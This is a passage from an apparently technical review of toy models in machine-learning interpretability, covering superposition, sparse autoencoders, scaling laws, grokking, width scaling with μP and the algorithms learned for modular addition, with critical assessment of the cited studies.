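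Very small networks can also fail to reach their best solution. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional models much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, and had to train each several times and keep the best. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes a toy model whose behaviour on medium-sized datasets didn't look like superposition at all, and the team worried that it might be a real counterexample. After trying a range of learning rates, they concluded that training had failed. A memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 samples, but the earlier networks had seemed to stop memorising well before that. The team blamed the small number of dimensions and expected the problem to be much less common in realistic models. A researcher who chooses a width of two or three to make the geometry easy to draw should therefore train many copies before interpreting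 any.

### What the data assume

The main experiments make four assumptions about features, and language may violate each of them.

| Assumption | Possible problem in language |
|---|---|
| Features occur independently | "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together |
| One number describes each feature | A day of the week has a place in a cycle |
| Features are rarely on, all equally so | Some words are thousands of times more common than others |
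| The researcher knows how many features there are | Nobody has a list of a language model's features |

Sparsity is the easiest assumption to defend, since most tokens don't refer to a given person or topic. Elhage and colleagues also relaxed the independence assumption. When features came in pairs that were always on together, the network stored the members of a pair at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and merged into one if it had less still. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. The team considered such correlations essential for understanding real networks, but had no general theory of them.

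### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model's activations are sums of a few overlapping feature directions, a researcher may be able to work backwards from the activations to the features. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to try. In a common version, a small network takes an activation vector $h$ from the language model, converts it into a much longer list $z$ and then reconstructs $h$ from that list:

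$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$. The second term penalises large entries, so most entries of $z$ are zero after training. Each column of $W_d$ is then a candidate feature direction, and the researcher looks at which texts activate it. A sparse autoencoder goes from a few dimensions to many features and back, which is the reverse of the toy model's order.

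Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, credit the superposition picture with motivating this method, which researchers have since applied to frontier language models. It often finds directions that people can interpret. But the researcher chooses the length of $z$, so the number of directions found isn't the number of features in the model. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder may also split one feature into several. More worryingly, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. (Researchers also test autoencoders on data whose true features they know.)

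We also can't infer superposition from neurons that respond to several unrelated features, even though superposition was meant to explain them. Suppose two features each lie along a different neuron's axis. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe networks that have more than enough neurons for their features but still develop such neurons because of their random starting weights.

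More direct evidence comes from the output of language models, where the features are easier to count because the output matrix has one vector for each token. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined this matrix in four families of open models and found that no token's vector had shrunk to zero. There were far more tokens than dimensions, so some of the vectors must overlap.

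Superposition in language models is partly confirmed. It is hard to doubt at the output, and interpretable directions from sparse autoencoders make it plausible elsewhere. To test for it directly in the inner layers, one could push the activations along one feature's direction and check whether other features change in proportion to their overlap with it. Showing that a push along a single direction changes the model's behaviour isn't enough, because that could also happen if all the directions were perpendicular.

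### Features with more than one dimension

Some features take more than one number to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for representations that don't break down into independent one-dimensional parts. It found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. A circle suits these concepts because Sunday is next to Monday, and a line running from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends.

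The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to calculate with days or months, for example to find the month four months after November. This is causal evidence that the circles are part of the computation, which a plot of the activations alone wouldn't provide.

The result contradicts the assumption that every feature is a single direction, but it is compatible with superposition, and the paper proposes a version of the hypothesis in which features can have several dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the known examples how common such features are, so one-dimensional data may still be adequate for studying many other features. But a toy model of calendar arithmetic with one independent feature per month would leave out the structure the language model uses.

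### Features that occur together

Prieto and colleagues kept the network from the 2022 toy model and replaced its random data with word statistics from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as "the". Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appear in a block of 20 lines. The features are still known exactly, but they now occur together as words do in real text.

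With these data, interference can help. If "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so interference from one to the other is often correct. The effect was strong for words connected with the Beatles. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very poorly, but in 81% of the real passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. If similar words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal. The same network therefore had both helpful and harmful interference, sometimes for the same word.

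Arrangements that look more like those in language models replaced the regular shapes. Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they usually accompany. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though their vectors overlapped. The limit of 1/2 in the two-feature example therefore depends on the features being independent.

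#### Correlations of the right kind

Elhage and colleagues had already tried correlated features but didn't see this, which Prieto and colleagues attribute to the kind of correlation. The earlier data contained separate pairs or small groups of correlated features. In real text, relatively few broad patterns, such as topics, account for much of the variation across thousands of words, so a network can store the patterns and reconstruct the words from them.

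Width and training settings also matter. In a smaller experiment with 12 features that had cyclic correlations, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension. In the word data, clusters were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but they returned when the team added weight decay. Weight decay penalises vector length, so it favours storing broad patterns over storing features separately. Storing $m$ patterns requires a total squared length of only $m$, while storing $d$ features separately and filtering out the interference requires about $d$.

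#### Two reasons for a circle

The same shape can also arise without correlations in the data, because its coordinates are useful for the calculation. Networks trained on modular addition form circles for this reason, although their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, using each pair of cities only once so that no cities tended to occur together. The network's activations still contained a map of the United States, from which a linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

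Months occur together in text, and a language model also calculates with them, so a circle of months in the model could come from either or both. Finding a circle in both a toy model and a language model therefore doesn't show that they share a mechanism. In a toy model, the researcher can remove the correlations from the data and see whether the circle remains.

In language models, related features cluster together and months form a circle, so the regular geometry of the 2022 toy model does not hold as a general description of them. Categories in language models can form polytopes, but Prieto and colleagues note that these differ from the regular ones in the toy model. The original work warned that its shapes might not generalise. The explanation based on correlations is partly confirmed, because it reproduces the clusters and circles, but the evidence so far is only a similarity in shape.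 Both toy models used the same network, so the difference in geometry came from the data.

### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law. Liu and colleagues used the superposition toy model to propose an explanation for part of this curve. They asked how the loss should depend on the model's width $m$ if the main difficulty is fitting too many features into too few dimensions.

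They changed the data so that some features were more common than others. In many experiments the frequencies followed the same kind of power law as in the picture-labelling task, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature of rank $i$ is on. On average, one feature was on at a time. All errors counted equally, so a feature mattered more only if it occurred more often.

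They also used weight decay to vary superposition without changing the data. A positive setting pulls the feature vectors towards zero, so only the most common features stay represented. They added a negative setting, which pushes every vector towards length 1, so that even rare features stay represented. They measured the result by counting the vectors longer than 1/2, which gives roughly $m$ features in weak superposition and nearly all $n$ in strong superposition.

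(Weight decay encouraged overlap in the word data of Prieto and colleagues, because correlated words can share short vectors. The count of vectors longer than 1/2 would miss many of those words, so it isn't a safe measure of superposition when features are correlated.)

#### Weak and strong superposition

In weak superposition, the loss comes from features that the network has dropped. If it stores the $m$ most common features perfectly and ignores the rest, then

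$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} p_i$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of a feature that is on. When $\alpha$ is greater than 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width would cut the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

In strong superposition, the network has dropped nothing and the loss comes from overlaps. When feature $j$ is on, the readout for feature $i$ picks up a false signal of about $W_i \cdot W_j$, and the error is the square of that. If many vectors of length 1 spread out evenly in $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$. The predicted loss is therefore

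$$L \propto \frac{1}{m}$$

and doubling the width halves it, largely regardless of how common each feature is.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They fitted the loss $L$ to the width $m$ as $L \propto m^{-\alpha_m}$, with a predicted exponent of $\alpha_m = 1$. In strong superposition, the exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. In weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss. Changing how many features were active at once changed the loss but not the exponent.

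The prediction fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. In the team's simulations, the exponent roughly follows the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, so it starts to rise when $\alpha$ passes 1.5. The team did not solve the model exactly, so this rule is unproven.

#### The comparison with language models

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature. They studied OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four text datasets. Token frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, well within the range where strong superposition predicts a loss proportional to $1/m$.

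They fitted the models' losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

The constant $L_0$ covers everything that doesn't depend on model size, including the inherent unpredictability of text. The fit allowed a different $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, but used the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ for all of them. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91 ± 0.04.

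They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a set of DeepMind models. The models' loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ with an exponent of 0.35 ± 0.02, and $N$ grows as $m^{2.52}$, so loss falls with $m$ with an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a vector of their own | About $m$ | All | All |
| Exponent of the loss when $\alpha$ is near 1 | Near 0 | 1 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
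| Mean squared overlap between vectors | Near 0 for stored features | About $1/m$ | Roughly $1/m$ |

The exponent is the most informative row because the two kinds of superposition predict very different values. If tokens are the right features, the result rules out weak superposition quite convincingly. Strong superposition is less clearly the cause, especially because both estimates are about two error margins below 1.

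#### How much does the match show?

The overlaps themselves are poor evidence. Take any unit vector in $m$ dimensions and a second one pointing in a random direction. The squares of the second vector's components along $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so the average squared overlap with the first vector is exactly $1/m$. An untrained output matrix with random vectors would pass the same test. The average can't go much lower either. For $n$ unit vectors, the minimum is

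$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

which for 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions is only 2% below $1/m$. The measurement does show that the vectors aren't all bunched together, but it doesn't distinguish a learned arrangement from a random one.

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in the toy model by looking at how much the overlaps varied. Trained vectors usually had more even overlaps than random ones, except when feature frequencies were very unequal. Evenness would be a better signature to look for in language models than the average overlap.

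Treating tokens as features lets the researcher know how many features there are and how often each occurs. But a language model also represents grammar, topics, facts and much else, and the number and frequency of those features are unknown. As Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers. Overlap between token vectors could limit the final step of prediction without being the main reason that wider models do better.

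Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so the fitted exponent combines the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues argue roughly, without measuring it, that the two effects should be similar in size if designers balance width and depth well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) separates the effects, predicting that one part of the loss is proportional to 1/width and another to 1/depth. The Pythia models are consistent with both predictions but cover too small a range of sizes to be conclusive, so the paper draws on other model families for further support.

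An exponent near 1 is not unique to superposition, because other theories predict a loss proportional to $1/m$. In one, many parts of a wide network do the same job with independent errors, which average out as the network grows. Liu and colleagues think this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, and that language models have no capacity to spare.

The toy model also differs from language models in how it was trained. Liu and colleagues pushed its vectors towards length 1 to reach strong superposition, whereas language models reach it without any such push. They didn't establish why, but they suggest that the usual loss for predicting tokens may favour superposition more than the toy model's squared error does.

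The link between superposition and scaling is partly confirmed. The predicted quantity roughly matches, but no intervention has shown that superposition is the cause. A stronger test would train language models of the same width and depth on the same text, vary only how much their token vectors overlap, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. Liu and colleagues cite the nGPT architecture as encouraging evidence, since it keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster than usual. But nGPT also constrains the activations inside the network, so its faster training may have little to do with overlap between token vectors.

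## Choosing the training settings: grokking

What a toy model learns depends on the training settings as well as on the network, the task and the data. In the picture-labelling task, the mechanism changed with the length of training, and in the superposition model, weight decay changed how many features the network stored. Grokking is a clearer case, because in a single run the network first memorises its training examples and later learns a general rule. Modest changes to the training settings can greatly lengthen the delay between the two or remove it.

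### What controls the delay

In Power and colleagues' division run, accuracy on unseen equations hardly moved until about step 100,000. The loss on those equations rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, so anyone who followed the usual advice to stop training when this loss rises would have missed the later improvement in accuracy. The team deliberately made this run extreme, switching off weight decay and allowing a million steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used a weight decay of 1 and at most 100,000 steps.

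The share of the data used for training strongly affects how long grokking takes. In another task, which combines rearrangements of five objects, the team measured the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen cases. When they trained on 25 to 30% of all cases, removing one more percentage point increased this time by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply it by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training data and on unseen cases rose nearly together, so there was little grokking to see.

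Weight decay helped more than any other change the team tried, and with it the networks needed less than half as much data as with most of the others. They generalised only when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was within a range of about a factor of ten. On some tasks they never generalised. For example, on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised, even when they trained on 95% of the equations.

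Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that the size of the initial weights matters too. They treat all the weights as one long vector and follow its length $w$. Many weight vectors of large length fit the training data, but the ones that also work on new data lie near a smaller length $w_c$. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data. After that, the training loss gives it almost no push in any direction, and only weight decay, at rate $\gamma$, slowly shrinks the weights:

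$$w(t) = w_0\,e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad t_{\text{generalise}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

Halving the weight decay doubles the wait. Doubling the initial weights only adds a fixed amount to it, $\ln 2/\gamma$.

They tested this with a "student" network that learned to copy a "teacher", a network with fixed random weights, from 100 examples:

| Student's initial weights | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.03 | Weight decay 1 |
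|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the usual size | Never generalises | Long delay | Generalises sooner |
| Half the usual size | No long delay | No long delay | No long delay |

For the large initial weights, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, as the formula predicts, and the time to fit the training examples didn't change.

Liu and colleagues used the same method to produce grokking on tasks where it doesn't normally occur. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the usual size. That network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around 1,000 steps, although less sharply than in arithmetic. Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated grokking in an arithmetic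 task by holding the weights at a small length. So grokking partly results from settings that few people would choose for a useful model.

### Why the general solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the changeover as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training data and a circuit that computes the answer. With weight decay, training minimises

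$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. More confident right answers lower $L_{\text{prediction}}$, but they require larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights, and training eventually favours the more efficient of the two. If the general circuit is more efficient but forms more slowly, the network memorises first and groks later.

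Memorising takes larger weights with each additional example, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising takes smaller weights than the rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on fewer examples than that. They tested this with one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 113 perfectly. Below a threshold number of training examples, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero, an effect they named ungrokking. The threshold was the same for all strengths of weight decay, as the theory also predicts.

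Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums. At least six clearly settled at partial accuracy, one at 83%, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is good evidence for this account, because nobody had reported it before the theory predicted it. But the theory relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues' best-known run did not use. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself is somewhat biased toward efficient circuits.

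### Lazy and rich training

Another explanation covers grokking without weight decay. It starts from the fact that a network can lower its loss without learning any new features. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a student of $n = 200$ hidden units that learns to copy a teacher with three:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$$

The inputs are points in a plane, so each $w_i$ can be drawn as an arrow. The two runs differ only in the output multiplier $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student's arrows grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's directions, which is called rich training. With $\alpha = 30$, the loss also falls, but training is lazy, meaning that the arrows hardly move and the network only reweights the random features it started with.

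A network with two weights shows why the multiplier matters. Suppose its output is $\alpha(ab - 1)$, both weights start at 1, and the target output is 3. With $\alpha = 30$, the product $ab$ has to reach 1.1, so each weight needs to grow by only about 5%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the product has to reach 31, so each weight needs to grow to about 5.6.

When the weights barely move, a linear approximation describes the network well:

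$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

In lazy training, the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ acts as a fixed list of features that depends only on the starting weights $\theta_0$. A lazy toy model is therefore a bad choice for studying a circuit that a language model builds during training, even if the toy model's loss curve looks good.

#### Grokking as a late change from lazy to rich

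Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network groks when its training starts out lazy and later becomes rich. It first fits the training data with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and only later learns features that generalise. The dataset also has to be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but small enough for it to fit the training data without generalising.

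A two-layer network trained on arithmetic modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked while its weights grew, which contradicts any theory in which grokking requires the weights to shrink. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, reducing the output multiplier to 0.15 nearly eliminated the delay, and raising it lengthened the delay. Adjusting the multiplier also removed grokking on the handwritten digits, with no change to the initial weights.

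On this account, large initial weights cause grokking because they make the network lazy. In the two-layer networks that Kumar and colleagues tested, laziness depended roughly on $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\alpha$ is the multiplier and $\sigma$ is the scale of the initial weights, so doubling the weights had about the same effect as quadrupling the multiplier. A researcher who varies the multiplier should also divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, as they did. Otherwise the multiplier also changes how fast the network's output moves from the start of training, making it hard to tell whether laziness or step size caused the result.

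*Position* (2025) argues for studying simplified linear networks first and treats grokking as a special case of bad initialisation. The remedies it lists include smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger target values.

The two explanations are compatible, because weight decay can help move a network out of lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast lazy phase followed by a slow rich one, and notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. But researchers still disagree about causes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the length of the delay as an unresolved problem and proposes a law for it.

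Network size and chance also matter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that a narrower range of network sizes grokked consistently as the modulus rose. With a modulus of 193, 197 or 199, no size in the experiment showed a delay in all ten seeds. A researcher who tries one size with one seed could easily and wrongly conclude that a task doesn't produce grokking.

### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

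There are good reasons to expect that language models don't grok, at least in the classic form. The toy networks train on a few thousand equations thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because the training loss and the loss on new data then fall together. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to have many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, but a sharp switch requires a gap between fast memorising circuits and slow general ones.

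A sudden improvement counts as grokking only if it comes after the model has fit its training data. Induction heads also form abruptly, but they form early in pretraining, when the model is still far from fitting its training text.

#### A 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on close to a single pass through its data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token goes through only a few of many alternative MLPs (the experts).

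Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once its average loss per token had fallen below a threshold and then stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense and chemistry questions. Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a certain number of texts, and mathematics and code required many more texts than the other subjects. The change from memorisation to generalisation happened at different times for different groups of texts and questions, which they call local grokking.

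This is probably not the same phenomenon. The main problem is the meaning of "memorised". Li and colleagues set the threshold separately for each subject so that 20 to 25% of the texts would pass before the final checkpoint, and in a robustness test they used thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. In the usual natural-log units, a loss of 1.5 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of

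$$e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$$

and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to 0.14. A model can reach that level by predicting text well, without having memorised anything. Li and colleagues themselves note that the loss on a text may settle before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation.

They also measured generalisation and memorisation on different tasks. Answering chemistry questions may be harder than predicting chemistry text, and that would produce a lag without any switch of mechanism. They also grouped texts by when the loss on them settled and questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar content. Grouping this way guarantees a plateau in one curve and a jump in the other, so only the order of the two and the distance between them are informative.

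The model began to route related texts along more similar paths through its experts after its loss on them had settled. This similarity closely tracked benchmark scores, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. But the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and quantities that change steadily tend to correlate, as with Trott's attention curves.

#### Small transformers that never generalise

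Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, looked for late generalisation in small transformers and didn't find it. They trained the networks from scratch on single-digit addition and subtraction, and held out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A network with about 1,500 parameters solved all four. Networks with 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters solved none by the end of training, and the largest still solved none after a run of 1.5 million steps.

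The training data were arithmetic and 50 statements about capital cities, not natural text, although Barron and White call this pretraining. The result is also weak evidence against grokking, partly because there were only 196 training problems. Varma and colleagues warn that with so few possible inputs, memorising may remain the more efficient solution even with all the data. In the main comparison, the largest network also used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the usual one in Power and colleagues' experiments, which only worked within a narrow range of learning rates.

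#### Grammar in early pretraining

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues for having no held-out set to compare with the training data, and for fine-tuning the model before testing it. To match the classic experiment more closely, they trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

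For each pair, they checked whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text. Pairs with such a phrase stood in for training examples, and the rest for unseen ones. For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with a familiar phrase between 100 and 900 steps earlier than on the others. They also split the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times, and these splits rarely produced so large a lag.

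The lag is real, but word frequency could be a simpler explanation. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, and a model learns common words sooner whether or not it has seen a particular phrase. The random splits don't control for this. The team also chose the five patterns from a collection of 67 after removing some, including those that the models learned too early, too late or not at all. A sixth pattern passed these filters but showed no lag.

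| Study | Sign that the network has fitted the data | Sign that it generalises | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Nearly all training equations right | Unseen equations of the same kind right | From about 1,000 steps to nearly 1,000,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Low, stable loss on training texts | Benchmark scores after fine-tuning | Different for each group of data |
| Barron and White | Training problems right | Four held-out problems right | Larger networks never generalise |
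| Muckatira and colleagues | Pairs with a familiar phrase right | Pairs without one right | 100 to 900 steps |

Grokking is untested as an explanation of language-model pretraining. Both positive results show one measure improving before another, which also happens in ordinary learning. Neither study identified a memorising circuit in a language model and showed that a general one replaced it. A researcher could test this by repeating a small set of solved problems many times during pretraining and locating the parts of the model that recall the answers. If the toy account is right, removing those parts should damage performance on the repeated problems early on, but much less after the model has learned to solve new ones.

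### Shrinking a model but keeping its training dynamics

To make a small model train like a large one, it isn't enough to copy the settings, because the effect of a learning rate depends on the width of the network. Consider one hidden unit that adds up $n$ inputs:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_j x_j$$

At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Initial weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ keep the size of the sum the same at every width. Training updates don't cancel, because they all move $z$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so one step changes $z$ by about $n\eta$. The learning rate therefore has to shrink as $1/n$ to keep that change the same at every width.

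The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to every layer. It also makes the initial output weights proportional to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps very wide networks in rich training. GPT-3 is 96 times as wide as Power and colleagues' transformer, so μP with Adam would divide a hidden-layer learning rate chosen for the smaller model by 96 for use in GPT-3.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the benefit of μP with an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers of various widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the networks became wider under standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP. Researchers can therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow model, with less compute, and reuse it on wider ones.

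The theory behind μP describes extremely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues note that it doesn't fully explain why the method works at practical widths. Depth needs a separate rule, and it isn't yet clear whether it's better to divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. The two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. μP controls how much the activations change but not what the network learns, so a narrow model with the right learning rate could still develop a different circuit from a wide one.

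#### Reproducing the failures of large models

Training a large model sometimes fails with settings that work for a smaller one. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reproduced two such failures in small models by raising the learning rate. In one, the scores that set the attention weights grow out of control. In the other, the scores for the next token drift away from the log-probabilities they should represent.

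Remedies from large models worked equally well in the small ones. Normalising queries and keys before comparing them fixes the attention problem, and a penalty that stops the scores from drifting fixes the output problem. Their success at both sizes is much better evidence of a shared cause than a similar loss curve. Wortsman and colleagues also tested μP, which kept the best learning rate stable across sizes but didn't make training less sensitive to a bad one.

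The approach works best for failures that researchers already know how to recognise. Besides affecting stability, a higher learning rate may lead the small model to a different solution. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that large steps act like a penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss. A small model with a raised learning rate is therefore more useful for studying why training fails than for studying the circuits that a successful run produces.

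## Checking which algorithm was learned: modular addition

A small network that has grokked modular addition gets every sum right, but its accuracy doesn't show which algorithm it uses. The research group Google PAIR calls the task "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". Several teams have analyzed such networks, sometimes with identical set-ups, and reached different conclusions about the algorithm. Their disagreements show which kinds of evidence can distinguish one algorithm from another.

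### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. After the model grokked, they worked out its algorithm from the weights.

The algorithm treats each number as an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network then works as follows:

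1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. With $\theta_a$ for the angle of $a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angle of $b$:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

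3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Take 10 + 5 modulo 12, with one full turn divided into 12 steps of 30 degrees. The right answer is 3.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |

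The combined cosine is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0, and the combined sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is the position of 3. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 possible answers, the runner-up at any single frequency scores above 0.998, close to the right answer's 1, so the network needs more than one frequency. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, for a total near 0, while the right answer totals 2. An answer that is wrong by 16 still totals 1.96 across these two frequencies, so the network needs a third to lower it. The trained network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

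### The evidence for rotation

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. The map from the MLP to the outputs consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations.

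The attention heads helped with the multiplication. In two of the four heads, the share of attention given to each number varied as a wave and multiplied a vector containing a wave of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly amplified the embeddings.

Interventions supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

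They also used their knowledge of the algorithm to track what the network learned during training. *Restricted loss* measures how well the network does with only the five key frequencies, and *excluded loss* measures how well it does on the training data without them. The network had memorised its training data by epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary loss on unseen sums stayed flat. The loss on unseen sums dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Someone tracking only accuracy would have concluded that the circuit formed thousands of epochs later than it did. The measures still can't predict when grokking will happen.

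### Same circles, different algorithm

Finding circles in the weights doesn't establish that the network rotates one number by the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gave both numbers the same weight and so couldn't be used to multiply. Both learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy.

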